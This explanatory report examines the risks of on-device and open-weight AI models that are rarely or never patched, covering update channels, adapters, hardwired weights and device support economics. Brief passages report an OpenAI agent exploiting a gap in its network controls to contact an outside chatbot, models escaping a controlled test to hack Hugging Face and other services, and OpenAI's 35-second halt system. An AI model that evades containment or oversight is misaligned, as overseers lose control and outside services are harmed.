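# Risks from billions of small AI models on devices that are rarely or never updated

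## Who can change a model in a data centre and who can change one on a device

The best-known AI systems are large hosted models, which run on their providers' servers in data centres and answer users over a network. Smaller on-device models now do similar work on the user's own phone, laptop or car, sometimes with no connection to the company that trained them. Engineers call these machines edge devices, a term that also covers routers, cameras and appliances.

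The difference matters most when somebody finds a fault. A company can replace a hosted model for all its users by changing what its own servers run. To repair an on-device model, it has to get a new version onto every device that has the old one, and some of those devices will never receive it.

### Weights, adapters and patches

The assistant on a recent iPhone, for example, uses some models that run on the phone and others that run on servers. In June 2026, Apple described the third generation of these models, with two that run on the device and three on servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion, uses between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time, and runs only on Apple's most capable hardware.

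Most of those parameters are weights, which are numbers that determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer adjusts them over trillions of fragments of text until the model predicts the next fragment well, and then training stops. When the phone's owner asks for a summary of a long group chat, the phone turns the words into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights. The last layer produces a score for every fragment that could come next. The phone picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this changes the weights, so telling the assistant that it got something wrong does not fix the model, and every other phone with the same weights can make the same mistake.

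A model has to be compressed to fit on a phone. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, 3 billion weights fill 6 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for one feature on a phone. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Apple's technical report on the previous generation (2025) gives 2 bits per weight for its on-device model, which reduces 6 gigabytes to about 0.75. Two bits allow only four values. Apple reports that training went smoothly with −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale learned during training. If the scale is 0.05, a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.025, the nearest available value. A hardware survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), disputes that the scheme was a uniform 2 bits, and Apple itself reports using 4 bits for the table that turns words into numbers. Such coarse rounding lowers the model's quality, and *Securing LLMs in the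 Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can also weaken the effect of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

To recover some of the lost quality, Apple added adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what each layer does while the main weights stay frozen. Other adapters specialise the same base model for particular features, and Apple lets outside app developers train their own. The assistant a person uses therefore combines base weights, one or more adapters, filters that check inputs and outputs, the operating system, and the firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware).

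A patch is a change to any of this software, or to the weights, that removes a known flaw. If the summaries kept dropping the word "not", Apple could retrain the base model, ship a new adapter, or add a check that catches the error before the owner sees it. Apple would install the patch for its server models on machines it controls, and the next request from any user would go to the corrected version. For the models on phones, Apple would still have to get the finished patch onto each phone.

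### Five powers over a model in use

The table compares what a developer can do once a model is in use. The middle column assumes the maker still issues updates. The last column covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

| Power | Hosted model | On-device model, maker still issuing updates | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing how people use it | Provider can log and monitor requests, unless it has designed the service not to | Maker sees only what the device sends back | Developer sees nothing |
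| Limiting use | Provider can refuse requests, close accounts or vet users at any time | Maker sets limits before sale and can tighten them by update | Whoever runs the copy can remove the limits |
| Correcting it | One replacement reaches all users | Each device has to download and install the change | Developer can publish a better version; nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdrawing it | Provider stops running it | An update can disable it on devices that accept the update | Websites can stop offering it; existing copies go on working |
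| Tracing misuse | Provider can compare activity across accounts | Most of the evidence stays on the device | No central record exists |

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a central system for stopping a model's output. Its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and that output also stops if the control system itself goes down. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, the halt acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher did not write a stop function into a particular program. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly cache the last permission they received, and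 OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

The figure describes research jobs inside the company, so it does not measure how fast OpenAI would withdraw a product from the public. It also counts from the order, which leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents, working on a training task, found a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job. Even so, a few hours is short compared with the time it takes for a change to reach customers' devices.

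Once a model is public, OpenAI relies on automatic blocking and on investigation after the event. AI agents and staff look for users who are carrying out cyberattacks, working on biological weapons or trying to copy the model, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. The company also restricts some capabilities to vetted specialists. All of these measures depend on requests passing through its servers.

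A company that runs a model in a data centre usually has all five powers, but it can choose to give some of them up. Apple says that its server system, Private Cloud Compute, never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. If the system works as described, Apple has given up much of its ability to see and trace use but can still correct or withdraw the models.

Not every on-device model loses all five. July 2026 guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that AI on edge devices is often hybrid: the device does the computing, while a cloud service supplies model updates, collects measurements or acts as a fallback. But Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, warns that disconnected systems cannot rely on the cloud for live detection, new policies or revocation, so any checks they need must already be on the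 device.

Microsoft was writing for organisations, which as customers take over much of what a cloud provider used to do. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can monitor it, restrict it and switch it off, but a household with a talking appliance has nobody to do this. The maker, an app developer with an adapter, the owner and sometimes an attacker who has got hold of the device can each change a single copy. Only the maker can change the other copies too, and only on devices that accept its updates.

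### Why released weights cannot be withdrawn

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." The weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original and runs without any signal from the developer. Deleting the original does not affect the copies, and no register shows where they are.

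The provider of a hosted model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but must rely on users to install it. Companies that built products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined users will look for a copy on another site or from a friend. The copies may also become less safe, since anyone with the weights can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

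This is arguably too strict a standard. Delisting a model does reduce its spread, and a release matters only to the extent that it adds to the danger from models and tools people already have. This added danger is called marginal risk, and for a weak model it may be close to zero. But, as the safety report also notes, a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Irreversibility makes this worse, because a developer who misjudges one release cannot take it back when the total risk becomes clear.

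*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk from released weights as international and irreversible. It therefore directs most of the effort to work done before release: filtering the training data and testing worst cases, including deliberate retraining for harm. The rest goes into tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation.

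Developers can also lose control of weights they never chose to release. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer could neither correct nor stop the copy, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The weights of a closed on-device model are more exposed because they are stored on hardware that belongs to somebody else. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to tie a model's encryption to the individual device where they can, so that a copied file is useless elsewhere.

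### Five reasons a model may be unpatchable

A model is unpatchable when, in practice, it cannot receive a patch. That can come about in five ways.

1. The device has no update channel. Its maker never built a means of sending it new software or new weights.
2. The maker has ended support. The channel may still work, but the support period, the time during which the maker supplies updates, is over and nobody is writing patches.
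3. An update exists but is not installed. The owner has put it off or switched updates off, the device lacks the space, or it stays offline.
4. The weights have been copied beyond the developer's reach. Open release does this by design, and theft or leakage would do it by accident.
5. The weights are fixed in hardware. The designer has built them into a chip, or into memory that nothing can rewrite after manufacture.

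Some of these situations are easier to reverse than others. A maker that has ended support can still issue another patch, and an owner can install an update they have put off. A device with no update channel needs a technician or a replacement. If the weights are built into the chip, the maker could still correct some behaviour if it had left room for an adapter or a filter in rewritable memory; otherwise the part has to be replaced. This limit does not apply to Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, which the phone keeps in ordinary flash storage. Once weights have been copied, no fix will reach every copy, even if the developer is willing to issue one.

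A device can also receive updates while a model on it does not. If the iPhone's owner uses an app to download an open-weight model, the phone may install every update Apple issues for years, but the downloaded file will stay the same. A count of up-to-date phones would therefore miss the unchanged model.

### The case for and against each arrangement

Data centres carry their own risks because a hosted model puts a great deal of capability, and many people's dependence on it, in one place. A theft, a faulty change or a bad management decision affects all the users at once, and can also harm people who never signed up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. These powerful models belonged to a single company whose containment had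 failed. The same concentration also let the company halt parts of its training for two weeks while it worked on the problem.

On-device models are weaker than those in data centres, at least for now. In 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Apple wrote that its 2025 on-device model was not meant as a chatbot for general knowledge. The gap between open and closed models is much narrower. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But a leading open-weight model may need several servers and does not run on a phone. Developers can, however, train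 a small model on the output of a large one, so the limit on what a phone can do keeps moving.

Local models have real benefits. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of the policy literature, Sokhansanj (2025) mentions researchers who have used local models to anonymise radiology reports, and argues that lawyers could use them to keep clients' secrets off other companies' servers. A local model also works offline. No provider can raise its price, censor it or discontinue it, and no single company's collapse would disable every copy. Privacy is likely but not certain, because many devices arrive with cloud services switched on, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes.

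Sokhansanj's main complaint is that AI regulation is based on the assumption that models run on publicly visible hardware, in data centres large and costly enough for inspectors to find. Much of the policy literature rests on the same unstated assumption. Inspectors have no comparable site to visit when a model runs on a laptop. The argument is persuasive about who can be inspected but weaker as evidence of harm, as Sokhansanj acknowledges, because misuse of local models is hard to trace and researchers have mostly studied large closed models, from which he has to extrapolate the dangers.

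## Which devices carry models and how those models are updated

Most people who have a language model on a phone or laptop got it with the operating system or browser, and the company that supplied it also decides when to replace it. The best counts of these models therefore cover Google's and Apple's.

### How many devices have a language model

Gemini Nano, the language model Google builds into Android, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to *Gemma 4*, a post on Google's blog for Android developers (McCullough, 2026).

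RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, estimated in *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in December 2025. It based this on Apple's shipments of about 247 million iPhones in 2025, the large majority of which could run Apple Intelligence. The estimate leaves out Macs, iPads and older phones, so the true number is probably higher.

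RSAC estimated that far fewer people, between 100,000 and just over 1 million, were using other companies' apps that call on Apple's model. It counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple was showcasing in September 2025 and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review. Most of the tenfold range comes from that assumption. The estimate does not cover Apple's own features.

Google's Chrome browser also downloads a version of Gemini Nano, about 4 gigabytes in size, to desktop computers that are powerful enough. Google does not publish how many devices receive it, according to *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* (That Privacy Guy, 2026), by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff. He used hypothetical totals of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices, or roughly 3%, 15% and 30% of Chrome's users.

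The Android and Apple figures add up to about 340 million devices, although one counts devices on which a model is available and the other devices able to run one. Hanff's highest figure for Chrome would bring the total to a little over 1.3 billion. "Billions" of devices with language models is therefore a projection, but a plausible one, because at the 2025 rate Apple alone would ship another billion iPhones in about four years. The total also leaves out cars, toys, cameras, the models built into Windows and apps that carry their own models.

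The figure of "billions" is easier to defend if it includes the much smaller models that phones have used for years to recognise faces, sort photographs and turn speech into text. These pose a different sort of risk from language models, which take instructions in ordinary words and can increasingly operate other software. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so the worst an attacker can usually do is make it pick the wrong one.

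### What small models could do in 2026

Google is basing Gemini Nano 4, the next version of its phone model, on the open-weight model Gemma 4. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes two sizes for Android. Both handle text, images and audio, and the family supports over 140 languages. The smaller model behaves roughly like one with 2 billion parameters and the larger like one with 4 billion. Google planned to put Gemini Nano 4 on new flagship phones later in 2026 and to add tool calling, which lets a model use other software.

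Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) tested early versions of both alongside the existing Gemini Nano 3 on a Google Pixel 10 Pro XL. The speeds are in tokens, or fragments of text.

| Model | Average speed | Answer to 3x + 27 = 48 | Number of r's in "strawberry" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Nano 3 | 9.6 tokens per second | 8 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast | 19.1 tokens per second | 7 | 2 (wrong) |
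| Gemini Nano 4 Full | 5.3 tokens per second | 7 | 2 (wrong) |

All three worked out the change from a $20 note, set the right time for a reminder and summarised a short passage well. Google had advertised the Fast model as up to four times as fast as its predecessor, but the reviewer measured about twice the speed. The model also wrote so much more text that it often finished no sooner. The test covered only a handful of questions on one phone with unfinished software, but it suggests that these models are useful for small jobs and can still make silly mistakes.

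Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, accepts text, images and speech, and can reason and use tools. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how it fits on a phone. Many large models use only a few of their parts for each token and choose new parts for the next one. A phone that kept those parts in flash storage would spend most of its time fetching them. Apple instead uses a separate small network to choose the parts, and keeps the same ones in memory for many tokens. When Apple announced the model in June, it had published no benchmark results, only its own finding that people preferred the model's answers to those of the previous generation.

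Apple made the model by distillation, training it on the output of Google's Gemini models. The built-in models on both main phone platforms are therefore now derived at least partly from Google's models.

Laptops can run bigger models than phones can. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on his laptop, as he reported in his post *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

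### How long frontier performance takes to reach consumers

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) that a model running on one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could match the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of those open-weight models need far more than one card, so the newer figure does not replace the older one.

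Neither estimate is about phones. A gaming card can draw 450 watts, many times what a phone can supply, and has more memory for the model. Epoch AI's data include one model of roughly the size a phone can run, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025 with 4.2 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of October 2024. That would be a lag of under ten months. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52%, against 77% for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The closest match on that exam is Claude 2.1, from November 2023, which makes the lag more than 20 months.

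Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the scores suggest. One to two years seems a reasonable guess for a phone, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two tests of one model.

A lag measured this way applies to the newest small models, but the model on a particular device may be much older, depending on how its maker sends out updates.

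### How Chrome replaces its model

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a short test of the computer's graphics processor when a website or browser feature first requests Gemini Nano. Depending on the result, it downloads a version with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor can run the model on the main processor instead, and the rest do not receive it. If the user closes the browser before the download finishes, the download resumes the next time the browser starts, provided that is within 30 days.

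From then on, Chrome checks for a new model each time the browser starts. It always downloads the whole model, because the weights can change so much between versions that computing and applying the differences would be slow. The old model keeps running until the new one is ready. Chrome then swaps in the new model, and the only disruption is that a request in progress may fail.

Chrome checks daily for new adapters, such as the one for proofreading, but not for new base models. Someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks could therefore receive a corrected adapter but not a corrected base model. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so a new base model needs new adapters.

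When every update sends the whole model, even a small correction requires a large download. Hanff calculated that sending 4 gigabytes to 100 million devices comes to 400 petabytes. Google can afford to send that much, but a user on a slow or metered connection may not want to download 4 gigabytes.

Chrome also deletes models when free disk space falls below a certain level, when an organisation's administrator turns the feature off, or when the user has not met Google's other conditions, such as having suitable hardware, for 30 days. Updates are subject to nearly the same conditions as the first download, so a computer that stops qualifying also stops receiving new models. Because Chrome then deletes the old model, an outdated copy should not stay there for much more than a month.

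Websites have less control. A site can use the model in a visitor's browser, but its code cannot check which version it is. Users can look up the version on an internal Chrome page, but few will. If a shop finds that one version gives customers wrong answers about refunds, it cannot identify which customers have that version. It can only stop using the model for everyone or wait for Google to replace it.

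### The dispute over Chrome's download

In May 2026, Hanff drew wide attention with his complaint that Chrome installs the model without asking. On 23 April, he had set up a new browser profile on a Mac and left a program to visit websites with it, with nobody touching the keyboard or mouse. Chrome installed the model the next day in 14 minutes and 28 seconds, according to the operating system's log of file changes, and unpacked it in the same batch as a security update. Hanff argues that EU privacy law requires consent before storing such a model on a person's device, since Chrome works without it.

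Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* (2026) confirmed part of this. Its reporter found the file on one Mac, deleted it, and saw it return several minutes later. The file was missing from a second Mac and from a colleague's laptop, which fits Google's account that the download depends on hardware and use. Google replied that Chrome has offered the model since 2024 and uses it for security features such as scam detection. Google also said that in February it began rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff seems to have missed that setting.

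Hanff's concern about consent is reasonable, but the silent delivery he objects to also makes quick repairs possible. Asking permission for every new version would leave many old ones in use, because people ignore such requests. Google could get most of the benefits of both consent and quick repairs by asking once, before the first download, and then updating without asking again.

In his log, the folder for the newly installed model had the version number 2025.8.8.1141. This appears to be a date, which would mean that Chrome was giving new users in April 2026 a model more than eight months old. The model may not have needed any fixes, but an automatic update system only delivers what its maker has produced, so a fully updated device can still have an old model.

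### How Apple and Android do it

Apple updates its on-device model through the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the model changed with version 26.4 and changes again with version 27. An owner who stays on 26.3 keeps the earlier model. RSAC reports that version 26.4 also added Apple's defences against a prompt-injection attack, in which outsiders plant instructions in a model's input.

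This is slower than Chrome's method because the owner has to accept a large update to the whole phone to get a new model. But the model is easier to track, since an app can identify it from the type of phone and its operating system version. Apple tells developers to retest their prompts after each change and, if necessary, keep different prompts for different versions. A new model can break an app tuned to the old one even if it follows instructions better overall.

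Outside developers who trained their own adapters had to retrain them whenever Apple changed the base model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of the model. A developer with users on several versions had to train an adapter for each, put them all on a server, and have the app download the right one.

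Apple has now ended support for adapters. When a developer asked on Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit* when the tools for version 27 would appear, the reply was that Apple was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Apple's page about the training tools now lists their last release as incompatible with version 27. When users upgrade, an app that relied on its own adapter will have to use Apple's general model or a different one. Some developers of these apps may well hope that users delay upgrading.

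On Android, a system service called AICore holds the model and lets many apps share it. Each app doesn't need its own 4 gigabytes of weights, and a better model benefits all of them. Chou and Chang write that code made for Gemma 4 will work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

But a new generation of the model needs hardware that can run it. The preview was designed for the latest AI processors from Google, MediaTek and Qualcomm. On other phones it initially ran on the main processor, more slowly than the finished product should. Google announced Gemini Nano 4 for new flagship phones, so at least some of the 140 million devices that already had Gemini Nano will probably keep using an older generation. Google could still correct the older models, but it would have to maintain several generations at once.

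### Apps with their own copy, and files with no updater

An app can also include its own model. Since version 27, Apple's software tools have let developers use any language model, either on a server or on the device. The app's developer is then responsible for updating the model, and if the developer goes out of business, nobody updates it.

Phone apps do not normally carry their own large models because the models are too big. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* argues that most apps cannot practically download and run a model with billions of parameters, so developers have good reason to use the one Apple provides. This argument is weaker for a computer with a large disk and a fast connection.

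When people download an open-weight model directly, usually nothing checks for a newer version. Some programs that run these models may offer newer versions, but the user has to choose one.

Google builds Gemma 4 into Gemini Nano 4, which it can replace on phones that accept updates. It also releases Gemma 4 under an open licence, so anyone can keep a copy. If researchers found a flaw in both models, Google could send a patch to those phones but not to the downloaded copies.

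### Weights built into a chip

In all these cases the weights are in rewritable storage, so somebody could replace them, at least in principle. A few companies and laboratories want to build the weights into the chip's arithmetic circuits instead. A processor normally spends much of its time and energy moving weights from memory to those circuits, and this design would avoid that.

Taalas, a Canadian company, has done this with a chip called HC1. In February 2026, its chief executive, Bajic, announced in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Taalas had compressed the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits made the answers somewhat worse. Meta had released the model in July 2024, 19 months before the chip came out.

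Taalas offered HC1 as a chatbot demonstration and as a service that other companies could reach over a network, not as an edge product. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to use the technology in data centres, next to its existing AI processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*).

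In a data center, the main drawback of fixed weights is cost. A Taalas chip can run only the model it was made for, so replacing the model means making a new chip. Taalas says this takes about two months, because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change. If someone finds a serious flaw, the operator can stop using the chip the same day and send requests to another machine. The owner of a car or toy with such a chip would have no other machine to use.

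*ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip of this kind for edge devices, with the base model in read-only memory and rewritable memory for adapters and the text being processed. The design could hold a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or one with 8 billion at 2 bits. In simulations it produced about 20,000 tokens per second, compared with 219 for a top gaming card. Wang and colleagues have not built the chip, and at 33 watts it would suit a car or a robot better than a phone.

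They defend the fixed weights by arguing that base models have nearly stopped improving, because developers have used almost all the available training data, and that replacements will be needed only every few years. This does not match what has happened since. Apple alone announced two new versions of its on-device model in the first half of 2026. Even if progress slowed, someone could still find a dangerous flaw in a finished model, which is a more pressing reason to replace it than a small gain in quality.

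*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also a design rather than a product, shrinks the model further by allowing each weight only three values, −1, 0 and 1, so the chip only has to add the input, subtract it or skip it. Its memory stores two weights per transistor. By the paper's estimate, earlier designs would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while a three-value model with 1 billion parameters would need tens of square centimetres, which is still a lot for a cheap device.

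### What an adapter can correct

Like HC1, both designs allow for adapters, which their designers present as the solution to fixed weights. How well this works depends on what an adapter does to a layer.

A layer multiplies its input, x, by a grid of weights, W. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model such a grid may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. An adapter leaves W alone and adds a second, much smaller calculation:

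output = Wx + BAx

If A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, they contain 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% of the number in W. But the adapter reduces the input to 16 numbers, so it can change the output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096, though the changes in those directions can be large.

An adapter is often enough to change how a model behaves. Apple recommended adapters for teaching its model a style, a format, a policy or a specialist subject. A toy maker could plausibly use one to stop a toy from discussing a topic or to correct an answer it keeps getting wrong.

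Zhang and colleagues tested adapters on three-value models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, an adapter with 0.22% as many weights as the model raised the share of reading questions answered in exactly the expected words from 3.8% to 12.1%. An adapter covering more of each layer, with 0.59% as many weights, raised it to only 13.6%. These experiments measured accuracy at ordinary tasks, so they do not show whether an adapter would reliably stop a model from giving dangerous advice, especially to someone trying to get it.

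An adapter also cannot erase what the model learned in training, which is still in W. The original behaviour comes back if the adapter fails to load or if somebody with access to the device removes it. A device with its weights in silicon and no update channel cannot receive a new adapter, so it will keep both the model and the adapter it had when it left the factory.

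## Why devices stay unpatched

A device can have a working update channel and still go years without an update. A fix usually passes through several companies before it reaches the owner, and any of them can delay or drop it.

### Where a fix gets stuck

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the Wi-Fi chip of a home security camera. The camera maker bought the chip from a supplier, along with software that only the supplier can change. If the supplier has moved on to newer chips and no longer maintains this one, there will be no fix, even if the camera maker wants one.

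If the supplier does fix the flaw, the camera maker has to combine the new software with its own firmware, test it on every model that contains the chip, and publish the result. It may do this only for the models it still sells. When a camera is sold under a shop's own brand, the factory that could write the update may have no contact with the buyers. Cameras in a warehouse keep their old firmware until someone buys and connects them. Once an update is available, the owner may still have to open an app and agree to it.

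A camera built around somebody else's open-weight language model would stay unpatched until the camera maker adapted, tested and sent out a corrected version.

On phones, the number of companies involved affects whether updates reach users. Apple sends new versions of its operating system directly to iPhone owners. Reisinger (2016) explained in Fortune that Google had to get phone makers to adopt each new version of Android and then hope that mobile networks would pass it on, and often they did not. Millions of Android devices were still running a version from 2010.

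That account is ten years old, but new versions of Android still spread slowly. Google released Android 16 on 10 June 2025, and by December it was on only 7.5% of Android devices, according to heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*. Much of the delay came from the phone makers. NoypiGeeks, a technology site, reports that Google's Pixel phones got the new version first, Samsung began its upgrades in September, and OPPO, OnePlus and Nothing followed in late autumn.

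In the same figures, 56% of devices ran Android 13 or older, and 17% ran Android 10 or older. By June 2026, Bayton's *Android versions*, a small independent database, listed Android 13 as out of support. Some devices had moved to a newer version by then, and a phone maker can keep patching an old version itself, so the 56% can't be read as the share of Android devices that had stopped getting patches. Few of the oldest phones could run a language model anyway. The figures are more useful as a hint of what today's AI phones will be running when they are five years old.

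Owners can also decide against an update. The British consumer group Which? (2025) surveyed Windows 10 users in September 2025, a month before Microsoft ended regular support for the system. Of those surveyed, 39% intended to upgrade their computer and 14% to replace it, but 26% planned to carry on without updates and another 11% were unsure.

Businesses also have trouble updating computers that are attached to other equipment. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch article for companies that manage other firms' computers, gives the examples of a shop till, a production line and a laboratory instrument. The equipment's supplier decides when the computer can move to a new version of Windows, and often it has not approved one or charges heavily for the upgrade. Customers tend to say that these computers are not connected to the internet, but they are often wrong.

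### Who pays for support

The maker of a camera or a talking toy is usually paid once, when it sells the product, but has to pay for support every year. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras at a profit of $5 each, then spends $150,000 a year on an engineer, testing and servers to maintain the firmware. The $500,000 profit would be gone in three years and four months. The numbers are invented, but any cheap product that lasts a long time has this problem. The company would do better to put the engineer to work on next year's camera.

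The maker also has little to lose by stopping updates, because much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the camera. If criminals take over the camera and use it to attack a website, it will probably keep working, so the owner may not notice. The website's operator has no contract with the maker and may never learn which brand of camera was involved. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The maker has more to lose when the harm falls on the owner, for example if a stranger watches the family through the camera or a toy gives a child dangerous advice, because the owner can then complain, ask for a refund or warn other buyers.

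Some buyers would pay more for a camera with ten years of updates, but only if they could tell which one it was. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tested how easily shoppers could find out how long a device would get updates in *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). Its staff acted as shoppers and looked up 184 products in 64 categories, including light bulbs, children's toothbrushes and blood glucose monitors. They spent up to three minutes on each product's page on the maker's website, then up to three minutes on a Google search.

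A search of 184 product pages found no support period or end date on 163 of them (88.6%). Google searches found one for 43 of those products, leaving 120 (65% of the total) with no answer from either method. Some of the answers were of little use. One page promised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had ended in 2021, according to another page on the same maker's site.

The survey measured what makers disclose, so a product with no stated support period may still get updates for years. But staff chose the products from lists of recommended and top-rated devices, and makers of cheap unbranded ones are unlikely to disclose more. When shoppers can't compare support periods, a maker that offers a long one pays for it without attracting more customers. Some governments have therefore begun to regulate support periods, as "Legal duties to support, correct and recall" explains.

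A maker can also charge separately for support, as Microsoft did with Windows 10. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* puts the price for businesses at $61 per computer for the first extra year of security updates, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. Microsoft offers consumers updates until 12 October 2027 for a single payment of $30, for 1,000 of its reward points, or at no extra cost if they sync their PC settings.

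### Windows 10 a year after support ended

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, so there is now a year of data on what people do when a maker stops issuing free patches. The table shows Windows 10's share of Windows computers, measured in two ways. StatCounter estimates the share from website visits, and its figures here are taken from TechRadar's *Windows 10 end of life has been and gone*, *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support* (Gelling, 2026) and the Dutch article. Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking computers, counts its business customers' machines, as described in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026).

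| Date | StatCounter, worldwide web traffic | Lansweeper, business computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | | about 50% |
| October 2025 | 41.7% | low to mid 40s |
| June 2026 | | 18.6% |
| July 2026 | 28% | 16.9% |
| September 2026 | 27.8% | |

Businesses have moved much faster than everyone else, probably because insurers and regulators ask them about unsupported software. Small businesses lag behind large ones, and healthcare has the highest share of any industry, at 23%.

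The number of PCs still running Windows 10 is less certain. Soon after support ended, Dell estimated that there were about a billion, half of them too old for Windows 11, according to MENA TECH's *Even after end of service, Windows 10 still has 1 billion users*. That seems too high, because if a billion PCs were 41.7% of Windows PCs, there would be about 2.4 billion Windows PCs in use. Dell also sells replacements for old PCs. Gelling's "hundreds of millions" is a safer estimate.

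Lansweeper also found far fewer computers that were too old to upgrade, with only 2.8% of the Windows 10 computers in its data failing to meet Windows 11's requirements. Companies replace computers more often than households do, and many of the oldest had probably gone by mid-2026, but replacement alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 50% and 2.8%. In businesses, at least, most of the remaining computers could be upgraded but haven't been. Healthcare is the clearest case, with only 1.1% of its Windows 10 computers unable to run Windows 11.

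Some Windows 10 computers still get patches because their owners signed up for the extra updates, but few businesses seem to have done so. According to the Dutch article, Lansweeper found in mid-2026 that only about 14% of Windows 10 machines had received them. That would leave around 14.5% of all the business computers in its data on Windows 10 without current patches. The true figure is somewhat lower because Microsoft still supports some special long-term editions.

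Libeer reports that the average Windows 10 machine has 1,903 known vulnerabilities, against 652 for Windows 11. These figures come from Lansweeper, which has a product to sell, and they overstate the danger, because attackers are known to have used only 2.4% of the Windows 10 flaws, or about 46 per machine. Libeer also describes a more worrying method called patch-diffing. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows 11, attackers compare the software before and after the fix to see what changed, then look for the same flaw in Windows 10. A patch can therefore put the computers that don't receive it in more danger.

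### Three failures

People who put off updates sometimes have a good reason, because an update can break a working device. On 7 August 2017, the smart-lock company LockState sent its 6000i locks firmware meant for its 7000i model. The locks could not reconnect to LockState's servers, so the company could not send a correction. LockState told Threatpost (2017) that the mistake affected more than 500 customers, about 200 of whom used the locks for Airbnb rentals.

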